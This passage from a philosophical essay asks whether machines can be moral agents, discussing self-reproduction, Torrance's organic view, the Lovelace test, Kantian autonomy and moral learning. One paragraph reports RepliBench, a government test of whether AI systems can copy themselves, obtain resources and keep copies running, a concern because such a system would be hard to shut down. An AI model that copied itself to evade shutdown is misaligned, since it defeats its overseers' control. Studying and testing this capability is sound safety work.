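The stored description also makes inheritance possible. A parent with a bent arm that can still build will produce offspring with a straight arm, because the description still specifies one, but the offspring will inherit any mistake in the description itself. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) includes this difference between damage to the parent and changes to its description in its definition of self-reproduction, and conjectures that a complete version of von Neumann's machine would satisfy that definition. Von Neumann's scheme also allows for an extra component that plays no part in reproduction. Changing the description of that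 component could alter what later machines do while leaving them able to reproduce.

*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* reports that von Neumann considered self-replication alone trivial, since even crystals do it, and that he wanted to know how complex a machine must be before its descendants can evolve.

### Copying and moral capacity

*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes a self-copying program with only 27 instructions, which runs on a network of simple artificial neurons. The program decodes a recipe, rewinds its tape and copies the recipe. Its output contains everything needed to rebuild the program and the network, and every later generation is identical. Few people would say that the program understands right and wrong because it can copy itself.

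Computer worms have larger effects. A worm that spreads through a hospital's network might make patients' records unavailable. We may blame whoever wrote it, but we don't blame the worm, because nothing in it responds to the fact that patients need their records.

These examples show that copying does not bring any moral capacity with it. They do not refute the copying claim, which is only that copying is necessary, but a defender of the claim has to explain what else copying contributes. The infertile girl described earlier does count against the claim, and so do people who lose their fertility without any effect on their moral agency. A man who has a vasectomy is no less responsible for a theft he commits afterwards, and women do not stop being moral agents at menopause.

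If we take "copy" literally, no human meets the requirement, because a child has two parents and is not a copy of either. Relaxing the requirement so that contributing to a child is enough would still exclude infertile people. Sterile animals do not support the requirement either. Mules are not moral agents, but neither are horses and donkeys, which can breed, so sterility cannot be the explanation.

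Another difficulty is that a machine's ability to copy itself depends on which parts are available. A robot that only has to snap together two ready-made halves could copy itself easily, but the same robot could not do it if it had only sand and copper ore. Von Neumann said that common sense must keep the parts "neither too large nor too small". That is acceptable in a theory of replication, but it would be absurd for a theory of moral agency to imply that a robot becomes a moral agent when larger parts become available.

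Researchers now test whether AI systems can copy themselves, mainly because a system that could spread to other computers would be hard to shut down. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into parts, such as obtaining money, computing power and a model's files, and keeping copies running. The best models of the time could do many of the parts separately but had trouble with others, such as passing identity checks, and the institute did not think they could yet do the whole task. Later models have done better on such tests.

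Even a perfect score on a self-replication test would not be evidence of moral agency. A copy of a model's files has the same capacities as the original, so if the original cannot recognise moral reasons, neither can its copies. Better security might also stop a model from copying itself without changing the model. A model's reasons for copying itself might be informative, for example if it had instructions not to. But we would learn as much from a model that could have copied itself and, for the right reasons, did not.

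### The stakes of a lineage

The case for the lineage claim is stronger. Without reproduction, natural selection could not have produced human moral capacities. Reproduction also gives a lineage something like a stake in what its members do, since a line of animals that neglect their young will probably die out.

The point about selection helps explain how humans became moral agents, but it does not establish the lineage claim. Things can evolve without being able to reproduce themselves. Waibel and colleagues' food-sharing robots evolved although none of them could build or copy anything, because the experimenters' computer copied the successful genomes. If robots like these eventually evolved into moral agents, they would have a lineage but still be unable to reproduce themselves.

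It is also doubtful that a lineage can have anything at stake. Suppose the last member of an old family happily decides not to have children. The family line will end, but nobody is worse off. Her ancestors might have been disappointed, but that would be because they had wishes of their own, not because the line had any.

What is good for the lineage can be bad for the individual. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* that reproduction and homeostasis, the regulation of an organism's internal state, suggest standards of well-being that can conflict. A Pacific salmon that swims upstream, spawns and dies has done well by the standard of reproduction but very badly by that of homeostasis. Moral agents are individuals, so if having something at stake is important for moral agency, we should look at what is at stake for the individual.

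### Torrance's organic view

The philosopher Steve Torrance presents the most serious version of the self-maintenance claim in his 2005 paper *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*. On this view, only an organism can be a moral agent or a moral patient in the full sense, and a mere machine can be neither, however intelligent it is. Torrance says that the view may be wrong or need careful qualification.

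The view relies on the idea that a living thing, unlike a stone, has something to lose because its existence depends on its own activity. The philosopher Hans Jonas emphasised that an organism lasts only as long as it keeps taking in new matter and getting rid of old.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called the process by which a living system makes its own parts "autopoiesis", or self-production. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need. If either fails, the cell soon ceases to exist. A car also needs upkeep, but a mechanic provides it, and a car can remain a car for years without it.

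Maturana and Varela at first described autopoietic systems as a special kind of machine. Later writers, including Varela, argued that self-maintenance also gives an organism purposes. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium needs energy to survive, whether or not anybody is watching. By contrast, petrol is good for a car only because people want to drive it. Ezequiel Di Paolo added that self-maintenance alone is all or nothing. In his view, things can go better or worse for an organism only if it can also respond to threats before they kill it.

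Bacteria maintain themselves but are not moral agents, so Torrance needs further steps to connect self-maintenance with morality. In the version of the argument he develops most fully, only organisms can have feelings, only beings with feelings can be moral patients, and only moral patients can be moral agents. If all three are correct, a machine that does not maintain itself cannot be a moral agent.

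Torrance admits that the last step is open to challenge. He imagines a ski resort that lets a computer decide each day whether a slope is safe to open. Like a cable car, the computer has no interests, yet people might hold it accountable for a bad decision in a way they would not hold a faulty cable car accountable. A defender of the organic view can reply that this is only a useful way of talking, and that resenting the computer would make no more sense than being furious with a washing machine. This reply seems right. The computer may be accountable in Floridi's weak sense of being the source of a harm, but that does not make it blameworthy.

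Torrance still needs a positive reason to think that a moral agent must have feelings. Torrance's *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* (2008) suggests that moral agents need "empathic rationality". A computer might correctly predict that an action will hurt someone, but if it has never felt anything, it cannot identify with that person. Torrance thinks such identification is an essential part of moral thinking.

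This view has some merit, but it is unclear how much feeling a moral agent would need. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can still understand that it is wrong to burn a child, and act on that understanding. They do have other unpleasant feelings, such as grief, which may help them understand what pain is like for others. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel discuss a more extreme case from the philosopher David Chalmers, a version of Spock who is conscious and rational but never experiences pleasure or pain. They use him to ask who counts morally, but he is also a plausible moral agent, since he could understand that other people suffer and be scrupulously fair to them. Semler would go further and say that a robot with no consciousness could respond to moral reasons.

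Even if a moral agent must have feelings, it may not need to maintain itself. Someone who depends on a ventilator and a dialysis machine is still a moral agent. A defender of this requirement can reply, correctly, that the patient's cells still maintain themselves. But then the requirement is about cells, and it is hard to see why a person's ability to recognise a moral reason should depend on whether their cells are repaired by themselves or by a machine, provided that the person thinks and feels the same.

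Many religious traditions describe angels who need no food and cannot die, and some of these angels rebel and deserve punishment. Angels may be impossible, but people who tell these stories do not seem to misunderstand what a moral agent is, which suggests that having to keep oneself alive is not part of the concept. Torrance can still argue that in the actual world only self-maintaining things have feelings, but that would be a scientific claim about consciousness that would need evidence from biology and psychology.

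### Objections about sentience

The philosopher Fabio Tollon criticises the organic view for relying on sentience, the capacity to have feelings. He argues that the view does not say clearly which creatures are sentient, so we fall back on intuitions that favour animals like ourselves. He gives the example of fish, which people tend to assume feel little because they have no facial expressions we recognise and we cannot hear them cry out. But some fish use tools and cooperate, and their mental abilities often match those of other vertebrates. We might misjudge an unfamiliar machine in the same way.

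Tollon also argues that we can never check whether a being is really sentient or only seems to be. He compares our position to a television game in which players guess whether someone's story is true, except that the storyteller eventually reveals the answer and nobody can do this for sentience. He proposes that we treat a being as a moral patient if its behaviour, along with evidence about how it works and how it relates to others, gives us enough reason.

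These are good reasons to be careful, but they do not show that the organic view is false, because a condition can be hard to check and still be the right one. Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, had already given a similar answer to philosophers who think that moral status depends on social agreement, arguing that astronomers may disagree about how to establish that there is life on a distant planet, but either there is life there or there is not. Tollon also does not challenge part of Torrance's argument, since he accepts for the sake of discussion that every moral agent is a moral patient. Tollon's most damaging point may be that defenders of the organic view still need to show a causal connection between being an organism and being sentient.

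### Machines that look after themselves

The organic view does not require a natural origin. Torrance allows for artificial organisms, and says a machine that really maintained itself would no longer clearly be a machine. In the 2013 paper, he considers laboratory-grown creatures whose bodies are very similar to ours. He thinks they should have the same moral status as humans, and that it is surely irrelevant that somebody made them.

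In the same paper, Torrance gives self-maintenance a smaller role. He lists eleven conditions that might help us judge whether an artificial agent is conscious and therefore what moral status it has. One is that the agent maintains itself by exchanging energy with its surroundings. Others concern its nervous system, childhood, social life and ability to report its own experiences. He expects people to disagree about how much weight each condition should have. Self-maintenance counts in a machine's favour here, but Torrance no longer says that a machine without it must fail.

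It is also unclear whether self-maintenance has to be biological. Sullins's *Ethics and Artificial Life* discusses the hypothesis that life is a set of computable functions that could exist in any medium. If this is true, a program might be alive, and the organic view would not exclude it merely for being software. Torrance treats the question as open. But a program that repairs its own files would still depend on a computer that people built and keep running, so a defender of the organic view could reasonably question how far the program maintains itself.

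Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have the goal of preserving itself, as living things do. They observe that people usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but don't ask whose goals they are. They suggest using soft robotics, which builds machines out of flexible materials, to make something between an ordinary robot and an organism: a robot that regulates its own condition. The state of its body would influence its behaviour roughly as feelings influence ours, and under certain conditions it might come to care about what it does.

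Suppose a delivery robot has a soft skin, and when the skin tears, the robot slows down, avoids sharp objects and looks for a patch. We can say that it treats the tear as something bad without mentioning its owner's plans. This robot goes beyond the homing robots described earlier, which only had to keep their batteries charged.

However, a self-regulating robot like this would not fully satisfy Jonas, because its goal of survival is separate from what keeps its body intact, at least until it has to produce its own parts. If its engineers deleted that goal, the robot would still be intact the next day, whereas an organism that stopped maintaining itself would soon stop existing.

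An agent can care about itself without caring about others. The delivery robot might protect its skin by pushing a child into a thorn bush. To be a moral agent, it would also have to recognise that the thorns are bad for the child and treat this as a reason to stop. Having its own injuries might help it learn what an injury is, as Torrance's remarks about empathy suggest, but it would not necessarily make the robot care about injuries to others, since cats can be injured too and still play with wounded mice.

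### Patients or agents?

Much of this debate is about moral patients, since a being that has to work to stay alive can plausibly be harmed. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel defend the possibility, which Torrance's version excludes, that some living things without feelings matter morally for their own sake. They note that sunlight and water are good for a plant even if it is not conscious. They also think that if we found microbes on another planet, we would not destroy them as casually as we kill bacteria with antibiotics, and that their scientific usefulness might not be the only reason. Some artificial life might have the same kind of value.

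These arguments do not imply that plants or microbes are responsible for anything. Xenobots, tiny living machines that researchers make from frog cells, show the difference between deserving moral consideration and being morally responsible. They can move through water, gather loose cells and heal after damage, and one version can replicate. *Consider the Xenobot* argues that such a technology meets many of the criteria that environmental ethicists use to decide what deserves moral consideration. A xenobot comes much closer than any chatbot to maintaining itself, but it would make no sense to blame one for bumping into another.

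The risks of getting the answer wrong also differ. Tollon thinks it is better to show concern for a machine that does not need it than to deny concern to one that does. Torrance had already warned that people might spend resources on the illusory needs of huge numbers of machines, but Tollon's advice is still reasonable when it would take few resources to follow. It does not apply to moral agency because, as Torrance notes, if we assign too much responsibility to machines, we may overlook the people who designed, bought or used them. If an automated system injures someone and we are not sure whether it is a moral agent, treating it as one might mean excusing its manufacturer.

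## The view that moral agents must be able to create

Some people think the real reason machines can't be moral agents is that they never contribute anything of their own. A robot that repairs its own skin, for example, still has only the goals its engineers gave it. On this view, a moral agent must be able to create. That could mean originating something its maker did not put in, giving itself the law it acts on, or finding a new response when existing rules don't help. An agent can have one of these abilities without having all of them. A monk who keeps a thousand-year-old rule because he sees the point of it may give himself a law without originating anything, and a jingle writer may produce original tunes while living by whatever rules his boss lays down.

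### Lovelace's objection

In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished building. Ada Lovelace wrote in her notes on it that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If this is true of every computer, a machine's kind acts seem to be its programmer's acts, carried out through the machine.

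In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to think machines could originate anything, but replied that this did not show that no machine ever could. He answered the claim that machines never do anything "really new" by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from what they were taught. He also disputed the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had done his own calculations in a hurry.

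Turing expected critics to say that such surprises reveal only his carelessness. He replied that being surprised takes the same "creative mental act" whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. He also thought that the objection relied on the false assumption that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone who writes down the rules of chess has not discovered all the good games, so a machine that finds one may have added something, even though its programmer supplied the rules.

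Turing was right about the fallacy, but it is easy to make a machine unpredictable without making it original. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to say what more a machine would have to do. They were unimpressed by Turing's reply, which they called "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports. In their test, an artificial agent A, designed by H, passes if:

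1. A produces some output o, such as a story.
2. A produced o by a process it could repeat, so o is not the result of a fluke.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Suppose a program writes a story in which a thief returns a ring out of guilt. The program meets the third condition only if its designers cannot explain how it produced the story. It fails if, for example, they find that it drew "guilt" at random from a list of motives and inserted it into a stock plot.

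The blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015) quotes a passage in which Bringsjord and colleagues discuss a factory robot that mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper. Some designers see the result as the first step towards a new kind of car. Bringsjord and colleagues deny that the robot originated anything. If the cause was a rare hardware fault, the robot fails the second condition. If it was a programming bug, the robot may repeat the mistake, but the programmers can explain it once they find the bug. The blogger asks who deserves the credit if the robot doesn't. The best answer seems to be the designers who recognised that the mistake was worth keeping.

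*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that no machine could pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could eventually explain its output. Even if the system learns, they could work out what data it would have needed. This is doubtful for today's large networks, since their builders often cannot explain a particular output. But Bringsjord does not seem to think that this is enough for creativity. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), he agrees that surprising results, including those of deep learning, are not creativity.

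The test is flawed because it measures the designer's knowledge. If two teams independently built the same program, and one team understood it much better than the other, the program could pass with one team and fail with the other, although it does exactly the same things. Explaining how someone arrived at an idea also doesn't make the idea less original. Historians have traced how Charles Darwin arrived at natural selection, partly through reading Thomas Malthus on population, and Darwin still deserves credit for it.

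Riedl's own test drops the condition about the designer. A human judge asks for a particular kind of work that meets certain constraints, such as a story about a dog that never mentions the dog, and decides whether the machine has succeeded. According to the survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), the machine's score is the average number of challenges it passes per judge. This score measures only how well the machine meets other people's requests.

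*Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) offers a better account of creative ability. On this account, a creative agent has already produced at least one novel and valuable thing and could do so again in pursuit of a goal, not by chance. How the agent acquired this ability does not matter. The paper also rejects the idea that creativity is a virtue, because someone can be creative in designing instruments of torture.

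That last point makes it hard to see why moral agency should require originality in general. An inventive torturer is no more a moral agent than an unimaginative one. The best argument for requiring originality is that an unoriginal machine only passes on its designer's choices, but this repeats the argument from design, and the earlier replies to it apply.

### Being surprised

Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, thinks that Turing dismissed Lovelace too quickly because "surprise" has two meanings. In the trivial sense, anything unexpected surprises us, such as a bus that comes early. In the other sense, a surprise makes us reconsider our understanding of the world or our place in it, as discovering a foreign culture might. Delacroix is more concerned with whether anything can surprise a machine in this deeper way than with whether machines can surprise us.

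Some machines are hard to surprise even in the trivial sense. A system that learns by Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as evidence comes in, can become so certain that new evidence hardly changes its estimates. Suppose a care robot has to estimate how often residents accept help with washing, and starts by treating every rate as equally likely. After n residents in a row accept, it estimates the probability that the next will accept as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 998 acceptances, this is 999/1,000. If the home then changes its policy and the next ten residents all refuse, the probability falls only to 999/1,010, or about 98.9 per cent. Engineers can prevent this by making sure the system always keeps some uncertainty.

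Delacroix thinks this still would not give a machine the deeper kind of surprise, which depends on habit. A human habit is a pattern so ingrained that it takes effort to notice, and breaking it can be painful, as people who give up smoking find. She thinks many of our moral views rest on such habits, which have bodily feelings attached, so an encounter that disrupts them can shake us. A machine can replace one pattern with another, but she doubts that doing so would be anything like a bereavement.

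This may be a real difference between people and machines, but it does not seem to be a condition of moral agency. A woman might give up meat the day she hears a good argument against eating it, and never miss it. She would have changed with less effort than most people need, but that gives us no reason to think she responds less well to moral reasons. Delacroix worries instead that machines whose moral views changed by another mechanism would end up with views we could not understand, so she doubts that we should want to build autonomous moral agents.

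### Giving oneself the law

Immanuel Kant thought that a moral agent must be autonomous in the literal sense of giving itself the law. The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, in which something other than the agent's own reason, such as a desire or somebody's orders, determines what the agent does. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because he fears being caught acts heteronomously, whereas one who does so because she sees that cheating is wrong acts on a law she gives herself.

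Kant asks us to "give ourselves the law" by testing our maxims, the principles on which we propose to act, rather than by writing our own moral codes. We test a maxim by considering whether we could will everyone to act on it. For example, a man who needs money might borrow it by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. His maxim is to make false promises whenever he needs money. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he could no longer get money by making one. So he cannot will that everyone act on his maxim while also relying on it himself.

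Everyone who applies this test correctly should get the same answer, so there is no room for a personal morality. When a reviewer complained that Kant had offered a new formula but no new moral principle, Kant asked in a footnote to the *Critique of Practical Reason* who would want to invent a new principle of all morality, as if the world had been ignorant of duty until then. The self-legislating agent makes the law its own by recognising the law's authority, much as a student who did not discover Pythagoras's theorem can see for herself that it is true by following a proof.

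If Kant's test for maxims is a matter of consistency, perhaps a computer could carry it out. Thomas Powers considers this possibility in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, along with the problem that new information can overturn a conclusion the machine has already reached. For example, "I will not open other people's letters" looks like a good maxim until we learn that one letter contains a bomb. Even a program that handled such cases well might not be autonomous in Kant's sense. It would also have to accept the test because it understood why the test matters, and not only because a programmer made it do so.

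Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that machine ethics has no good way to build a Kantian agent. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents this argument as a dilemma. If engineers fail to make the machine autonomous, it is not a moral agent on Kant's view. If they succeed, they have made a being with dignity merely as a means to their own ends, which Kant forbids. They would also have to give it rights like ours, which Tonkens assumes they do not want to do.

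Tonkens adds that the two projects have conflicting aims, because engineers want a robot that always acts ethically, while a Kantian agent must be free to act immorally. His example is a military robot that could not hold its fire when it had sound orders to shoot. White agrees that such a machine would be a tool, and that calling its control system a "moral governor" would be close to a contradiction in Kant's terms. But White thinks engineers could have a different aim, like that of parents, who are responsible for how they bring up their children but expect them to become autonomous. He argues that we are morally required to create fully autonomous artificial agents.

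White's conclusion is much stronger than he needs. Tonkens's objection about means and ends concerns whether anyone should build a Kantian machine, and an agent can exist even if it was wrong to create it. A couple who have a baby only to secure an inheritance treat the child badly, but the child can still grow up to be a moral agent. The point about the freedom to do wrong is more serious, though Kant may not support it. He describes a holy will, such as God's, which necessarily acts as morality requires, and he does not think this makes it less rational. The military robot would be heteronomous because it follows orders to fire, whatever the reasons against firing.

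White also jokes in a footnote that Tonkens depends on outside help, since his account of Kant comes largely from Onora O'Neill. If relying on other people's ideas were enough for heteronomy, Tonkens would not be autonomous either. Someone can get all her principles from other people, rather than create them, and still satisfy Kant, provided she can see for herself why they are right.

### When the rules run out

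Turing considered another argument that people differ from machines, which is that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every situation. For example, a driver who has rules to stop at a red light and go at a green one might see both lights come on together. Stopping is probably safest, but it might cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that writing a complete set of rules seems impossible, but he denied that this sets people apart from machines. A machine could be subject to laws of nature, as our bodies are, without having a complete list of instructions about what to do.

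A less trivial example is a care home that uses a program to answer residents' questions. Its designers give it these rules, in order of priority:

1. Never say anything false.
2. Answer every direct question fully.
3. If there is still a choice, pick the reply that causes the least distress.

Elsie, who has advanced dementia, asks every evening when her husband is coming home. He died six years ago. Answering "He'll be back soon" would break the first rule, and asking what she would like for supper would break the second. The program therefore tells her that he is dead, and the third rule lets it choose only the gentlest wording. Elsie grieves as if she had never heard the news before. By the next evening she has forgotten and asks again, so the program tells her 365 times a year.

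The designers might add a rule against telling people with dementia about a death. But Tom, who is in the early stages, asks why his sister has not phoned. She died that morning, and the new rule would make him miss her funeral. The designers could add an exception for people who will remember the answer, but it would wrongly cover a resident who will remember but has asked never to receive bad news from a machine.

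A good carer would deal with both residents without a longer list. She sees that full answers matter because people need them to run their own lives. Tom needs to know about his sister, but telling Elsie the truth wouldn't help her in that way. So the carer says, "You're missing him tonight. How did you two meet?" This reply avoids lying to Elsie without making her grieve again. Many carers now know to reply this way, but someone had to come up with it first.

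Philosophers call this ability moral imagination. In his 1993 book of that name, Mark Johnson argues that we understand a concept like lying through clear cases, such as deceiving someone for gain, and use imagination to extend it to less clear cases. A rule that mentions only "saying something false" misses most of what makes the clear cases wrong. A program told to follow the purpose of its rules would still need moral imagination to work out what that purpose was and what would serve it in a given case.

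### New norms

Sometimes a person has to go further and challenge a norm that everyone around them accepts. Kitcher's example in *The Ethical Project* is John Woolman, a Quaker in colonial New Jersey. As a young man, Woolman wrote a bill of sale for an enslaved woman because his employer told him to. He felt uneasy and said he thought slavery was inconsistent with Christianity. When someone later asked him to write a similar document, he refused. He spent much of his life persuading other Quakers to give up slavery.

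Woolman shared his principles with other Quakers, who already believed that they should love their neighbours. His contribution was to see that this applied to the people they were buying and selling. As Delacroix says, we develop norms from earlier norms. She thinks it is a mistake to suppose that autonomy requires an absolute beginning, and mentions the French revolutionaries, who felt they needed a new calendar.

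Delacroix also identifies a training method, inverse reinforcement learning, that might leave machines unable to do what Woolman did. A system trained this way infers what people value from how they behave. She argues that this would tend to reinforce the status quo, because the system is unlikely to recognize the significance of isolated acts of moral courage. In Woolman's New Jersey, such a system would have observed many people trading slaves and one clerk refusing to do the paperwork, and it would probably have treated the clerk as an exception. This is a strong objection to the method, but it does not show that a machine couldn't notice a conflict between what people do and what they say they believe.

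In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that humans can reflect on their norms and revise them without fixed limit. Whether a society extends its moral concern to outsiders depends heavily on its circumstances, and people who feel threatened by disease or attack are more likely to exclude strangers. If that is right, moral change is largely something groups achieve under favourable conditions, so we should be careful about treating an individual's failure to start a reform as a sign that she lacks some capacity.

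### What current systems show

AI systems can now produce original work in mathematics. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Anyone can verify this by multiplying out the formulas. The result was novel and useful, and the system found it by pursuing a goal. It is therefore hard to argue that machines originate nothing, unless we set a standard that most mathematicians would also fail.

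This is not evidence of moral creativity, because automatic scoring could determine which of AlphaEvolve's programs were better. No one can write a scoring program for replies to Elsie without first deciding what matters in her situation. Similarly, if a system proved a famous conjecture and a computer checked every line, we could be certain that the proof was correct but still know nothing about whether the system would recognise a reason to be kind.

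Studies of moral advice look more relevant. Dillion and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), had Americans rate advice from the language model GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Dillion and colleagues also found that people preferred a GPT model's moral justifications to those of a representative sample of Americans.

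These ratings measure how good the advice seemed, and fluent writing may have raised them. They don't measure originality, and good advice on most of the problems people send to newspapers isn't original anyway. A model's vast training text probably includes many answers to similar letters. Giving advice is also different from acting on it. A better test would give a system that has to act pairs of unfamiliar cases that look alike but call for opposite responses, like Elsie's and Tom's, and check whether it tells them apart for the right reason.

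### Unoriginal people

The most serious objection to requiring creativity is that most moral agents show very little of it. If a bookkeeper who had never questioned the morality she grew up with stole from her employer, we would blame her, and her lack of original moral ideas would not excuse her. Turing thought that most human minds are unoriginal in a similar sense. He compared them to an atomic pile below critical size, because an idea that enters such a mind produces on average less than one idea in return. He thought only a smallish proportion of people respond with a whole theory. If moral agency required that much creativity, most people would not be moral agents.

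A defender can reply that the bookkeeper is more inventive than she looks. If she finds that a colleague who is about to retire has been making mistakes for months, she has to decide whether to tell him, and how to do it without humiliating him at his leaving party. Her upbringing taught her to be honest and kind, but not what to say on this occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues against Bringsjord and colleagues that people originate something in nearly every conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances.

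This reply is correct, but it makes the requirement much weaker. Language models also produce new sentences that suit the circumstances, so that kind of inventiveness cannot be what separates us from machines. In addition, the bookkeeper understands why humiliation would be bad for her colleague, and she uses that understanding to find something to say. But this is responding to a moral reason in an unfamiliar situation, which Gudmunsen's definition of a moral agent already covers.

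Blame may not require even this much. Himma asks only that a moral agent apply moral rules correctly in plain cases. A man so rigid that he would tell Elsie the truth every night might still know that he must not steal her purse. On Himma's account he is a moral agent, while on Gudmunsen's, whether he is one depends on how many other situations he can handle.

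## The view that moral agents must learn from humans

The bookkeeper, like most of us, learned to be honest and kind from the people who brought her up. Some philosophers think an agent can understand morality only by learning it from others. If those others have to be human, a machine that no human had taught could not be a moral agent, however intelligent it was.

### Practice under guidance

Aristotle thought that we become just by doing just things, as people become builders by building. Someone who keeps building badly becomes a bad builder, so the learner also needs a teacher. A girl may at first share her sweets only because her parents insist. If her upbringing goes well, she comes to enjoy sharing, feels ashamed when she is mean, and notices without prompting when another child has no sweets.

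Aristotle noticed that if we become just by doing just things, we seem to need the virtue before we can acquire it. He answered this puzzle by comparing virtue to grammar. A pupil may write a correct sentence by luck or because someone dictates it, but he knows grammar only when he writes from his own knowledge. Similarly, a person acts justly in the full sense only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a settled disposition.

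Howard and Muntean's networks, which learn from cases instead of rules, draw partly on this idea, as do the artificial virtuous agents that Stenseke (2025) proposes in *How to build nice robots*. Stenseke's agents acquire their dispositions by learning, and a reward signal plays part of the role that preferences play in people. He calls this reward "eudaimonic", after Aristotle's word for flourishing. He tested the design in a simulation called BridgeWorld, where the agents face dilemmas from game theory. He offers it as an adaptable plan for building machines with morally significant jobs, not artificial humans.

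Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, denies that training by rewards is habituation in Aristotle's sense. A child who learns to be good takes pleasure in good actions and feels discomfort at bad ones. A firefighting robot might assign a high value to saving lives and act on it, but it would not know what it is like to have a family waiting at home. Yang thinks that without such feelings the robot cannot perceive what matters morally. This resembles Torrance's argument about empathy, and if it is right, the robot would lack this perception no matter who taught it.

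A more basic problem is that Aristotle's account explains how people become virtuous, not how they become moral agents. We can still blame a man whose parents taught him to steal if he understands what theft does to its victims. Aristotle himself held people responsible for their vices. His account therefore supports the weaker claim that good moral agents need good teachers.

### Answering to one another

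Another argument is that moral concepts belong to a practice of holding one another to account. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I resent him only for the contempt. We feel resentment and gratitude in response to the ill will or goodwill other people show us. Strawson contrasted these attitudes with an "objective" one, in which we regard someone as a problem to manage or a patient to treat. We normally take this attitude toward machines.

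Stephen Darwall develops the argument in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him feel sorry for you, so that he sees your pain as a bad thing that anyone who can stop it has reason to stop. Or you might tell him to get off because he has no right to stand there. This second reason depends on your authority to make a demand of him and on his ability to recognise that authority. Darwall thinks moral obligations depend on demands like this, so nobody could understand an obligation without understanding what it is to make and answer a demand.

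Children learn what it means to owe someone an apology by taking part in the practice. Parents scold a three-year-old for hitting her brother and ask her to say sorry, long before she is fully responsible for anything. On this view, a machine that had only read about apologies would lack that understanding.

The argument gives good reason to think that moral agents must be able to take part in such a practice, at least if they have to be capable of responsibility. It is less clear that the practice makes them moral agents. According to Stenseke, some of Strawson's followers base responsibility on our practices of holding people responsible, while their opponents say that we can justifiably hold people responsible only if they already are. Stenseke thinks that capacities and practices shape each other over time. But he also mentions that societies with slavery refused to recognise enslaved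 people as moral agents, although those people evidently had the capacities. Those societies were wrong, and their mistake would be hard to explain if their own practice determined who was a moral agent.

Yang doubts that blaming a machine can have any point. We can reboot the machine or adjust its rewards, but this does not make it answerable to the victim, any more than kicking a rock that rolled downhill and injured someone makes the rock answerable. A company has no feelings either, but people bear the cost when a court fines it. This objection is again about what machines can feel, so teaching by humans would not be enough to overcome it.

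### Values that humans can recognise

The last, more practical argument is that a machine that learned from humans is more likely to care about things humans can recognise as moral. Suppose organisms in a simulated world treated keeping a fixed distance from one another as their most serious duty, and shunned any that came too close. We might not be able to tell whether they had a strange morality or none. If a machine returns a lost wallet and explains that the owner will be worried, we at least know what sort of reason it is giving.

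This is a good reason to teach machines, especially powerful ones. It supports claims about how machines could get values like ours and how we could recognise those values. But an agent could still be moral even if we failed to recognise its morality.

Gudmunsen wants artificial moral agents partly because they might not think as we do. He believes that human nature biases all our theories, and that asking more humans to correct this bias is like trying to dry yourself with a wet towel. A machine that had learned everything from us would probably share many of our mistakes. But we could not learn much from a machine whose values made no sense to us, so the most useful one would probably share only some of our values.

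### Five ways to teach a machine

Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers build a simple "child machine" and educate it, instead of imitating an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain had little mechanism and was mostly blank, like a new notebook. The teacher would send the machine reward and punishment signals, making it more likely to repeat whatever had led to a reward and less likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a punishment.

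Turing thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of the machine's education, because each one carries so little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before he could recite it. So Turing also wanted the teacher to give the machine instructions in a symbolic language. He had taught his own child machine a few things, but he admitted his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

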